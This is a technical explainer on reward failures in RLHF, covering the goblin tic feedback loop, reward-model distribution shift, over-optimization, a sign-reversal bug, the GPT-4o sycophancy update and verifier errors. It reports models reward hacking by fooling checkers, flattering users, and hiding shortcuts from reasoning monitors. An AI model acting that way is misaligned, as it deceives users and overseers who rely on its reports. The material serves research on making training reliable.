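OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the words became more common both with and without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion.

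The words had also entered GPT-5.5's SFT data, where OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words in Codex, its coding agent.

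### What OpenAI measured and what it inferred

OpenAI measured that the verbal tic had become more common, that the rise was concentrated in one personality, and that the reward favored responses containing the tic. It also measured a parallel rise without the Nerdy prompt and found the tic in later SFT data. From these findings, it inferred a feedback loop. In this loop, the reward favors a playful style, and some of the rewarded responses contain the tic, so the tic becomes more common in rollouts. Some of those rollouts become SFT data, which makes the next model more likely to produce the tic.

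The loop is plausible, and the formula for the best policy shows how it could build up. Suppose a tic appears in one response in a thousand and raises the reward by half a point, with β at 0.5. One round of RL multiplies the tic's odds by about 2.7, so it appears in 0.27% of responses. The KL penalty prevents a further increase as long as the reference policy stays the same. But if developers fine-tune a new model on those responses and use it as the next reference policy, the tic starts at 0.27% with no penalty. With the same reward, it reaches 0.73% after the second round and 2.0% after the third.

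However, OpenAI reports no experiment that isolates this route, such as training the same model with and without the reused responses. The parallel rise during RL suggests that the habit was already spreading from one prompt to others before any reuse. GPT-5.5 is also ambiguous evidence. Its SFT data contained the words, but it began training before OpenAI found the faulty reward, so that reward may have influenced it directly. The size of the effects is also unclear, because OpenAI reports how often the reward favored creature words (76.2%) but not by how much, and gives no starting rate for the 175% rise.

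### Controlled tests of how habits spread

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated part of the goblin case in small models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on responses that mentioned goblins, using a single system prompt in each training run, and then tested the models under both that prompt and others. How far the habit spread to other prompts depended on the training prompt. When trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the Qwen model mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under that prompt and 39.4% under others. In an experiment with a playful mentor persona, the gap between the training prompt and others was 61.9 percentage points, so the habit mostly stayed with the persona.

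That second result makes the spread from OpenAI's Nerdy personality look less inevitable. But commercial models go through many stages of training, and Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training can make later habits spread further. When they fine-tuned a model on goblin responses with no system prompt, then trained it to be sycophantic under a particular prompt, the sycophancy spread more widely, and the gap in sycophancy between that prompt and the others shrank from 20.7 points to 7.4.

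These experiments used SFT, whereas OpenAI's faulty reward acted during RL. In a separate RL experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a checker that it could fool. The model learned to reward hack, which means exploiting such a flaw instead of doing the task. It did so in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade reward hacking. A behavior rewarded under one prompt can therefore spread to other prompts through RL alone.

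The spread can also be prevented, at least in small models. Zhao and colleagues mixed the goblin data with the original model's responses to prompts without a system message. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 5.4% for Llama, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high. A model's old outputs can therefore help contain a habit if they predate it.

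*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking, makes the kind of comparison missing from OpenAI's account. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example solutions, some of which cheated, and the model kept cheating during RL. When they removed the cheating examples before SFT and ran identical RL, cheating stayed near zero throughout. Penalizing detected cheating during RL also worked without hurting real performance, but the detector had to run throughout training, whereas the data had to be filtered only once.

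Both remedies depend on knowing what to look for. A program can find a cheating solution because the solution fails a proper test, but a verbal tic can appear in a correct and well-written response. Filtering by reward would keep the tic if the reward favored it. Filtering by word can also remove good data. OpenAI checked "frog" along with the other creatures and found that most uses were legitimate.

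## Reward models scoring outputs unlike those they were trained on

Rewards can also become inaccurate during RL while the reward model stays the same, because the policy changes the text that the reward model scores. Developers train a reward model on comparisons between responses from the SFT model, earlier versions of the policy or other models. RL then pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses, many of which were rare or missing in those comparisons. This kind of difference between training data and later inputs is called distribution shift.

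### Shifted prompts and shifted responses

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates two sources of the shift. The reward model learns from prompts x and responses y with the distribution

D_train(x, y) = ρ_label(x) · π_ref(y | x)

but the policy later produces

D_θ(x, y) = ρ(x) · π_θ(y | x)

Here ρ_label is the mix of prompts in the preference data, and ρ is the mix on which developers use the policy. Developers can match the two mixes before training, but π_θ diverges from π_ref during training, and some divergence is intended.

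Changes in the responses seem to do more harm than changes in the prompts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated the inputs of a summary-scoring reward model from English into French, Spanish and German, then measured its accuracy and its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it is 80% confident.

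| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translation only roughly imitates how a policy's outputs drift, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced random words in increasing numbers. After a few changes to the responses, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, so it became overconfident. After many changes, its confidence had also fallen, and it was better calibrated than on the original text. Its confidence was therefore least reliable on responses slightly outside its training data, and a KL penalty tends to keep a policy in that range. However, they tested only one small reward model and do not claim that random word changes resemble any real shift.

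They also proposed a way to detect unfamiliar responses from the reward model's two scores in a comparison. It worked only moderately well on translated responses, with an AUROC (the chance of ranking an unfamiliar case above a familiar one) of 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. It is also poorly suited to RL because it treats high scores as a sign of familiar text, so a response that the reward model overrates would look familiar.

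Newer reward models can stay calibrated for longer. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a language model judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward. An answer key gave the correct answer for all 25,600 samples in each run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy did not raise its reward without getting more answers right. That is encouraging for questions with definite answers, but 100 steps is a short run, and the misleading rise in reward that Verma described lasted 13 times as long.

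### How a rare flaw takes over

Suppose the flaw in the earlier example, which appears in one of every thousand reference responses and earns an undeserved extra point, is an invented citation. The best policy multiplies the odds of a flawed response by e^(1/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Flawed share of the best policy's outputs | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
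| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns the flaw from an occasional output into the normal one. The flaw's rate reaches 13% at a KL divergence of only half a nat (the unit used with natural logarithms).

In a held-out test of 1,000 comparisons between the reference policy's responses, about two of the 2,000 responses are flawed. If the reward model gets both of those comparisons wrong, its accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. For a reward model that is right 75% of the time, chance alone moves the result by about 1.4 points.

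Repeating the test on the current policy's outputs helps, but it can miss the problem. The extra point causes a wrong ranking only when a comparison pairs a flawed response with a sound one. About 23% of random pairs are mixed in this way when β is 0.2, but only 8% when β is 0.1, because nearly every response then has the flaw and the extra points cancel. The reward model could therefore rank the outputs of a badly corrupted policy quite accurately. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to look for responses with unusually high rewards but weak support from independent checks, and to test the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it.

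### How far a policy can go before quality falls

Researchers saw this failure in video games before they saw it in chatbots. In Atari experiments from 2018, agents trained against a frozen reward model learned to raise the predicted reward while their actual game score collapsed. This is usually called over-optimization, meaning that the reward keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall.

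Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then declined.

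They compared RL with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

RL: R = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. By the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance. By the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is gone about 2.7 times as far out. The first formula also passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

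Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy did not over-optimize more than a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimization also occurs in DPO and related methods, which use no separate reward model, and that the RL formula fits them too.

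Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In a simplified model where the true quality of responses follows a bell curve, they prove that the gain over the reference policy is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where s is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to pick out better responses. The rest of the movement risks over-optimization.

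Extra data helps little because the useful KL budget grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons. If every response suited every prompt (p = 1), going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the budget from 11.0 to 13.3 nats and increase the largest possible gain by about 10%. Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-logarithm rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

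The theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing how good the responses are, and in the experiments every response came from one fixed reference policy. The limit therefore applies to collecting more comparisons of the same kind. It does not establish how much developers could gain by labeling the outputs of a policy that has already improved.

### Benchmark scores and the policy's lineage

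Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) stated that, everything else being equal, an improvement in the reward model "can be directly translated into an improvement for Llama 2-Chat", the policy trained with it. Nathan Lambert and Roberto Calandra argued in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) that RLHF suffers from what they called "objective mismatch", in which the objectives of its separate stages don't together match what the developers want.

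Later evidence supports Lambert and Calandra. Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks, which measure how often a model scores a good response above a bad one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on the widely used RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They then tested how well benchmark scores predict a reward model's results in best-of-16 sampling and RL. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results. The relationship was very different for RL. They used PPO to train the same policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute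 for AI. That policy averaged 54.1 on their tests before RL. The table leaves out three reward models with very low benchmark scores.

| Starting point of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (nine models) | Tulu's, alone or with Skywork's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B (two models) | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
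| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three models) | Tulu's, alone or with Skywork's | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The values in the last two columns are not comparable because they average different sets of tasks. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, while a Tulu-based one that scored only 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Among the nine in the first row, the benchmark score had almost no relation to the policy's performance. It was still useful for ruling out bad reward models. The worst one, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark, lowered the policy's score to 38.0.

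Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Sharing a pretrained model is not enough, so Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though both are built on the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their post-training. The researchers advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished checkpoint.

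Their experiment doesn't establish why lineage matters. The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 responses from the Tulu SFT model, so they could judge the policy's outputs at the start of training. Best-of-16 sampling moves only about 1.8 nats from the original policy, and PPO can move much further. Reward models that fail only far from the original policy would produce this pattern, but so might other differences, such as the scale of the scores. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a lower β, and the gap remained. Three reward models and one policy are weak evidence for a general rule, but the gap is large enough to make matching lineages a sensible default.

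The middle row of the table is more direct evidence of distribution shift. Its two reward models had the right lineage, but their preference data covered different prompts from those used in RL, and they did worse by one to four points.

### Reweighting old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats over-optimization as a statistical problem. A reward model cannot match human judgment everywhere, so training finds the best fit for the responses in its data. Those responses come from the SFT model, and the best fit for them is generally not the best fit for a later policy's responses. Similarly, the straight line that best fits one stretch of a curve is wrong for another, and more points from the first stretch don't help. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it stays wrong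 even with unlimited data.

Their remedy reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The loss becomes

L(φ) = E[w · ℓ_φ(x, y_w, y_l)]

w = π_i(y_w | x) · π_i(y_l | x) / (π_1(y_w | x) · π_1(y_l | x))

where ℓ_φ is the usual loss for a comparison, π_1 is the SFT model that wrote both responses, and π_i is the current policy. If the current policy is twice as likely to write the preferred response and three times as likely to write the rejected one, the comparison counts six times. With enough data, this loss leads to the best available reward model for the current policy, and it needs no new labels.

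Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too many resources, so Ackermann and colleagues retrained it every 100,000 samples. Each time, they also made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty and reset the value model and the optimizer. They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chat responses. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to label the comparisons and to measure how often each policy's responses beat the reference responses in the dataset.

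| Task and model | SFT | DPO | PPO | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B (GRPO in place of PPO) | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

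The full method beat ordinary RL in every row, by 3 to 28 points, although only the first row averages several runs. It also beat PPO, 70.4% to 57.0%, when GPT-4.1 nano did the labeling and judging.

It is doubtful how much of this comes from the weights. Each weight is a product of factors for every token, so the weights become enormous. If the current policy makes each token of a 50-token summary 1.2 times as likely, that response alone contributes a factor of about 9,100. For a 500-token response, the factor has 40 digits. A few comparisons would then dominate the rest, and the proven bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 9,100 into 1.009. This stabilizes training but makes the weights nearly equal, so the guarantee no longer applies to the method they tested.

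One of the paper's own experiments, a single set of runs with Pythia 1B on summaries, supports this. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Keeping the original reward model and only updating the KL penalty's reference raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The new reference alone therefore accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The full method's results varied by two or three points between runs, so the size of the remaining gain is uncertain. Stronger weights didn't help, as win rates stayed between 70% and 74% when the exponent rose from 0.001 to 0.03. The main ablation also lacks the natural control, a reward model retrained with all weights equal. The results are good evidence for the whole procedure but only weakly support reweighting.

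The correction also needs the probability of every response under the model that generated it. Developers can compute this if they sampled all the comparisons from one SFT checkpoint and kept it, but not if the responses came from people or from commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. Many preference datasets mix responses from many sources. Weighted preference optimization, a variant of DPO, avoids the requirement by using only the current policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues show that this is correct only if the original model was equally likely to generate every response, which isn't true of any useful model.

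### Adapting to new outputs without labels

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, which trains a reward model on labeled comparisons from one domain and unlabeled text from another, without needing probabilities. During RL, the unlabeled text could be the policy's latest rollouts. One output of the reward model is the usual score, trained on the labeled comparisons. A second output, called the critic, is trained to distinguish the two domains using the model's embeddings, which are its internal representations of the text. The rest of the model is trained to produce embeddings that keep the critic from doing this, so that the score has to rely on features that both domains share.

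The method rests on a bound for the error in the new domain:

ε_new ≤ ε_labeled + (L/2) · W

Here L limits how sharply the score can change between similar inputs. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Training reduces both this distance and the error on labeled data.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL on four kinds of transfer with a 2-billion-parameter model. It raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1% in transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% in transfer from clean text to noisy internet posts. With only ten labeled examples of safe and unsafe responses, it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. In the last test, a reward model trained on short fragments of arguments graded long student essays. DIAL raised its rank correlation with the true grades from 0.508 to 0.556, only about a seventh of the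 way to the 0.855 reached by training on labeled essays.

None of the four is a policy drifting during RL, where there is reason to expect more trouble. Hiding the language of a Korean question from the score does little harm, because the question deserves much the same judgment as its English original. But a policy's new outputs may differ from the old ones because they exploit the reward model. In the invented citations example, the flaw separates the new outputs from the old, so embeddings that hide the difference could make the flaw harder to penalize.

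Other methods update the reward model throughout the run. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model so that its scores can adjust as the policy drifts, and reports better results with little overhead. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) samples a group of responses from the current policy at each step, sorts them into good and bad examples using the reward model's own scores, drops the ambiguous ones and trains the reward model on the rest. If the reward model overrates a response, this method would label it a good example and could entrench the error. Ackermann and colleagues also tested a baseline that retrains the reward model on new outputs with synthetic labels, and it did worse than plain PPO in three of four comparisons. They found no public code for that baseline and wrote their own version, so these results may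 understate how well it can perform.

### Stronger penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

The easiest remedy is to raise β, but this limits good changes as much as bad ones. At β = 1, the overrated flaw stays at 0.27% of outputs, but so does an equally rare kind of response that really is one point better. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. When Ackermann and colleagues tuned β for PPO, the gold score improved but did not reach that of their own method. A stronger penalty is useful when developers can't measure quality during the run. If they can, stopping at the right moment may work just as well.

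An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, typically trained on the same comparisons from different starting points. It helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose that four out of five models overrate the invented citations by one point and the fifth does not. Averaging the scores leaves an advantage of 0.8 points, and at β = 0.1 the flaw still appears in 75% of the best policy's outputs. Taking the lowest of the five scores removes the advantage. Neither rule helps if all five models share the error, which often happens when they have the same pretraining and are trained on the same comparisons. Several studies have found that ensembles improve the final policy. In one of them, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Using an ensemble requires training several reward models and running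 all of them on every rollout.

Fresh labels are the most expensive of these options and the only one that adds outside information about the new outputs. For Llama 2, Meta collected human preferences in weekly batches, so each round of training had new comparisons, and it held out 1,000 examples from each batch as a test set. If labels are collected too often, people compare responses much like those they have already judged, and if they are collected too rarely, the policy has time to exploit the reward model's errors. Ackermann and colleagues did not include newly labeled outputs among their baselines, so their results don't show how much of the benefit of fresh labels their cheaper method provides.

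Training the reward model and the policy together also creates a shift. People label only the responses the policy produces, so new labels correct overrated responses more reliably than underrated ones. Overrated responses become common and labelers soon mark them down, while underrated ones become too rare to be labeled often. Suppose a good kind of answer makes up 5% of the reference policy's outputs and the reward model scores it one point too low. At β = 0.2, its share of the optimal policy's outputs falls to 0.035%. A batch of 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy would have contained about 100 such answers, but a batch from the new policy will probably contain one or none, so labelers have almost no chance to correct the mistake.

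Developers can reduce this problem by keeping the old comparisons in the training data and by pairing some of the current policy's responses with responses from the reference policy, which still gives the undervalued answer 5% of the time. These mixed pairs also expose overrated flaws more effectively. For the invented citations at β = 0.1, about 96% of mixed pairs would compare a flawed response with a sound one, compared with only 8% of pairs in which both responses come from the current policy.

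## Errors in passing the reward to the optimizer

An accurate reward can still train the wrong behavior if a program alters it on the way to the optimizer. The program may reverse the reward's sign, change its scale, mix it with other rewards, compute it from the wrong text or fail to find the answer. These faults can occur even on familiar responses that the reward model judges accurately.

### A reversed sign

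In 2019, a bug at OpenAI caused a language model to learn to write the text that people rated worst. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2 to continue book excerpts in a positive tone. Labelers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and the optimizer maximized the reward model's score minus the usual KL penalty. While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty.

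The paper doesn't describe the code, but the outcome suggests that one sign reversal affected the whole objective and another affected the penalty inside it. The penalty's two reversals would then have canceled out, leaving only the reward model's score reversed.

| What the optimizer maximizes | What the policy learns to write |
|---|---|
| r − β · KL | Fluent text with high scores |
| −r + β · KL | Text as far as possible from the reference, which soon becomes gibberish |
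| −r − β · KL | Fluent text with low scores |

The last row matches what happened. Its best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(−r(x, y)/β), so it still favors natural language but prefers the continuations that the reward model scores lowest. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The labeling and the reward model were both working correctly, but scoring such text low more reliably made the reversed reward favor it more strongly.

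The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished. A chart of KL divergence would probably have looked normal, since the penalty still worked. They suggest a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production. Labelers could have used it to halt the training, since they were reading the model's outputs before anyone at OpenAI noticed the fault.

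### Scores on a different scale

Changing the scale of the reward preserves the ranking of responses but changes how strongly optimization favors the high-scoring ones. If developers retrain a reward model and the new version ranks every response as before but with gaps three times as wide, the effect is the same as cutting β to a third, because the best policy depends only on the ratio of the scores to β. In the earlier example, the best policy at β = 0.3 invents citations in 2.7% of its outputs. With the wider gaps and the same β, it does so in 96%.

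Tests of ranking accuracy cannot detect this change, because they check only which response scores higher. The change can happen without a bug. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that fits a pair is one point if 73% of labelers agree and about three points if 95% agree, so clearer labeling instructions that raised agreement from 73% to 95% could triple the gap. Longer training can also widen the gaps, because once a reward model ranks all its training pairs correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers its loss.

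The usual remedy is normalization. Developers score a sample of responses from the reference policy, compute the mean μ and standard deviation s of those scores, and give the optimizer

r_norm(x, y) = (r(x, y) − μ) / s

Ziegler and colleagues did this to keep the scale consistent, since it could otherwise have changed each time they retrained the reward model. In runs that collected labels throughout training, they retrained it 19 times, each time with a new random final layer.

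Normalization also gives meaning to fixed scores, such as the −1 that Huang and colleagues gave to unfinished summaries. OpenAI's 2019 summarization runs also gave −1 to summaries without a line break in the required place. Because of normalization, that score was one standard deviation below the average reference response.

However, a single mean and standard deviation can hide differences between prompts. Bradley-Terry training leaves each prompt's average score undetermined. For example, two reward models may both have a score variance of 1 among responses to the same prompt, but the first gives every prompt the same average score, while the second's averages have a variance of 8 across prompts. The second model then has a total variance of 9 and a standard deviation of 3, so normalization shrinks the useful gaps between responses to the same prompt to a third of their size. This has the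 same effect as tripling β, even though both models pass the check for mean and variance.

GRPO normalizes rewards within each prompt's group of responses. Tripling every score also triples the group's standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. But normalization can also make small gaps count as much as large ones. In a group of two, rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0 and 1, so a difference that may be only noise has as much influence as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

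Another approach is to choose a target for the KL divergence and let β adjust. Ziegler and colleagues used this rule in some experiments, because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference:

e_t = clip((KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2)

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · e_t)

If the scores suddenly triple, the policy moves too far, the error e_t turns positive and β rises. β can rise by at most 2% per update, so it takes at least 56 updates to triple, and until then the policy trains with too weak a penalty. The rule corrects for a change in the reward's scale but not for a flipped sign, because a policy trained to get the lowest scores can meet the same KL target.

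### Rewards that change one another's influence

Developers often add several rewards together, and the balance between them can change even if each reward keeps its sign and scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

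OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined changes, including to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its early assessment, the company believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

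Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but separate tests can miss the combined effect of several changes. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and two new signals each favor the flattering answer by 0.6 points. With either signal alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.4 points, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of candor over flattery by 55 with one new signal and divides them by 7 with both. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published neither its weights nor an experiment that isolates the feedback reward. OpenAI also found that users' saved memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, an effect separate from the rewards.

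OpenAI did test the combined model before release, and none of its checks stopped the launch:

| Check | Result | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | None of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Did not block the launch | They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users |
| A/B tests with a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | The metrics lacked enough detail on sycophancy |
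| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response |

The A/B tests were also weak because their metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model that learned to please users at the expense of candor would score well on both the reward and these metrics, so the tests partly repeated the training objective. The expert testers' judgments were independent of this feedback. As with the Mars Climate Orbiter, people noticed an anomaly before the failure, but OpenAI discussed this one and decided to launch anyway. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and said it would let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B test results are good.

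### A grader applied to the wrong text

A grader's code must specify which part of the output to judge, because a rule meant for the model's answer may do harm if it is also applied to the reasoning. For example, a checker that searches the whole output for the correct number could accept a response in which the model considered that number and then rejected it. If a grader penalizes mentions of bad behavior in the reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by changing its behavior or by not mentioning it.

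*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report describing this as a small run, separate from any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the drop.

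### Correct answers that the verifier cannot read

A math verifier must find the final answer in a response, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the answer key. It can fail at any of these steps, for instance by treating "1/2" and "0.5" as different. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one audit, four configurations of widely used math verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, which were all mathematically identical to the key. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one configuration's failures on answers it should have handled. Another audit found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct.

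Two rates describe these errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

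Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J does to GRPO when errors are random. A correct answer earns an average reward of TPR and a wrong one earns FPR, so the gap between them is J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, which makes the gap in advantage J/σ. If p is the probability of a wrong answer and a single parameter controls it, then p changes at the rate

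dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Every other factor is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. Accuracy rises when J is above zero, drifts at zero and collapses below it. As long as J is positive, errors slow the learning but do not change where it ends, hence the "rate" and "fate" of the title.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems and adding random errors to the rewards. Accuracy improved when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts. But in practice, training ends before the slower runs catch up. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model reached 20.8% accuracy with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

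The formula may explain that last difference. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are wrong. A strict verifier with a TPR of 0.35 and an FPR of 0.05 gives an advantage gap of 1.1. A lenient verifier with rates of 0.95 and 0.65 has the same J but gives a gap of only 0.64, because rewarding so many wrong answers raises σ. Once most answers are right, the lenient verifier gives the larger gap, so leniency does more harm than strictness mainly on hard problems.

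### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A real verifier tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of response, which a policy can exploit in a way it can't exploit random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in controlled experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained base models to add and subtract lists of decimal numbers, with four answers per problem and up to 500 training steps. They could check every answer exactly, which let them add errors to the verifier while tracking the true accuracy separately.

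| What the verifier does wrong | Qwen3-1.7B, final accuracy | OLMo3-7B, final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects answers with a common LaTeX equation marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
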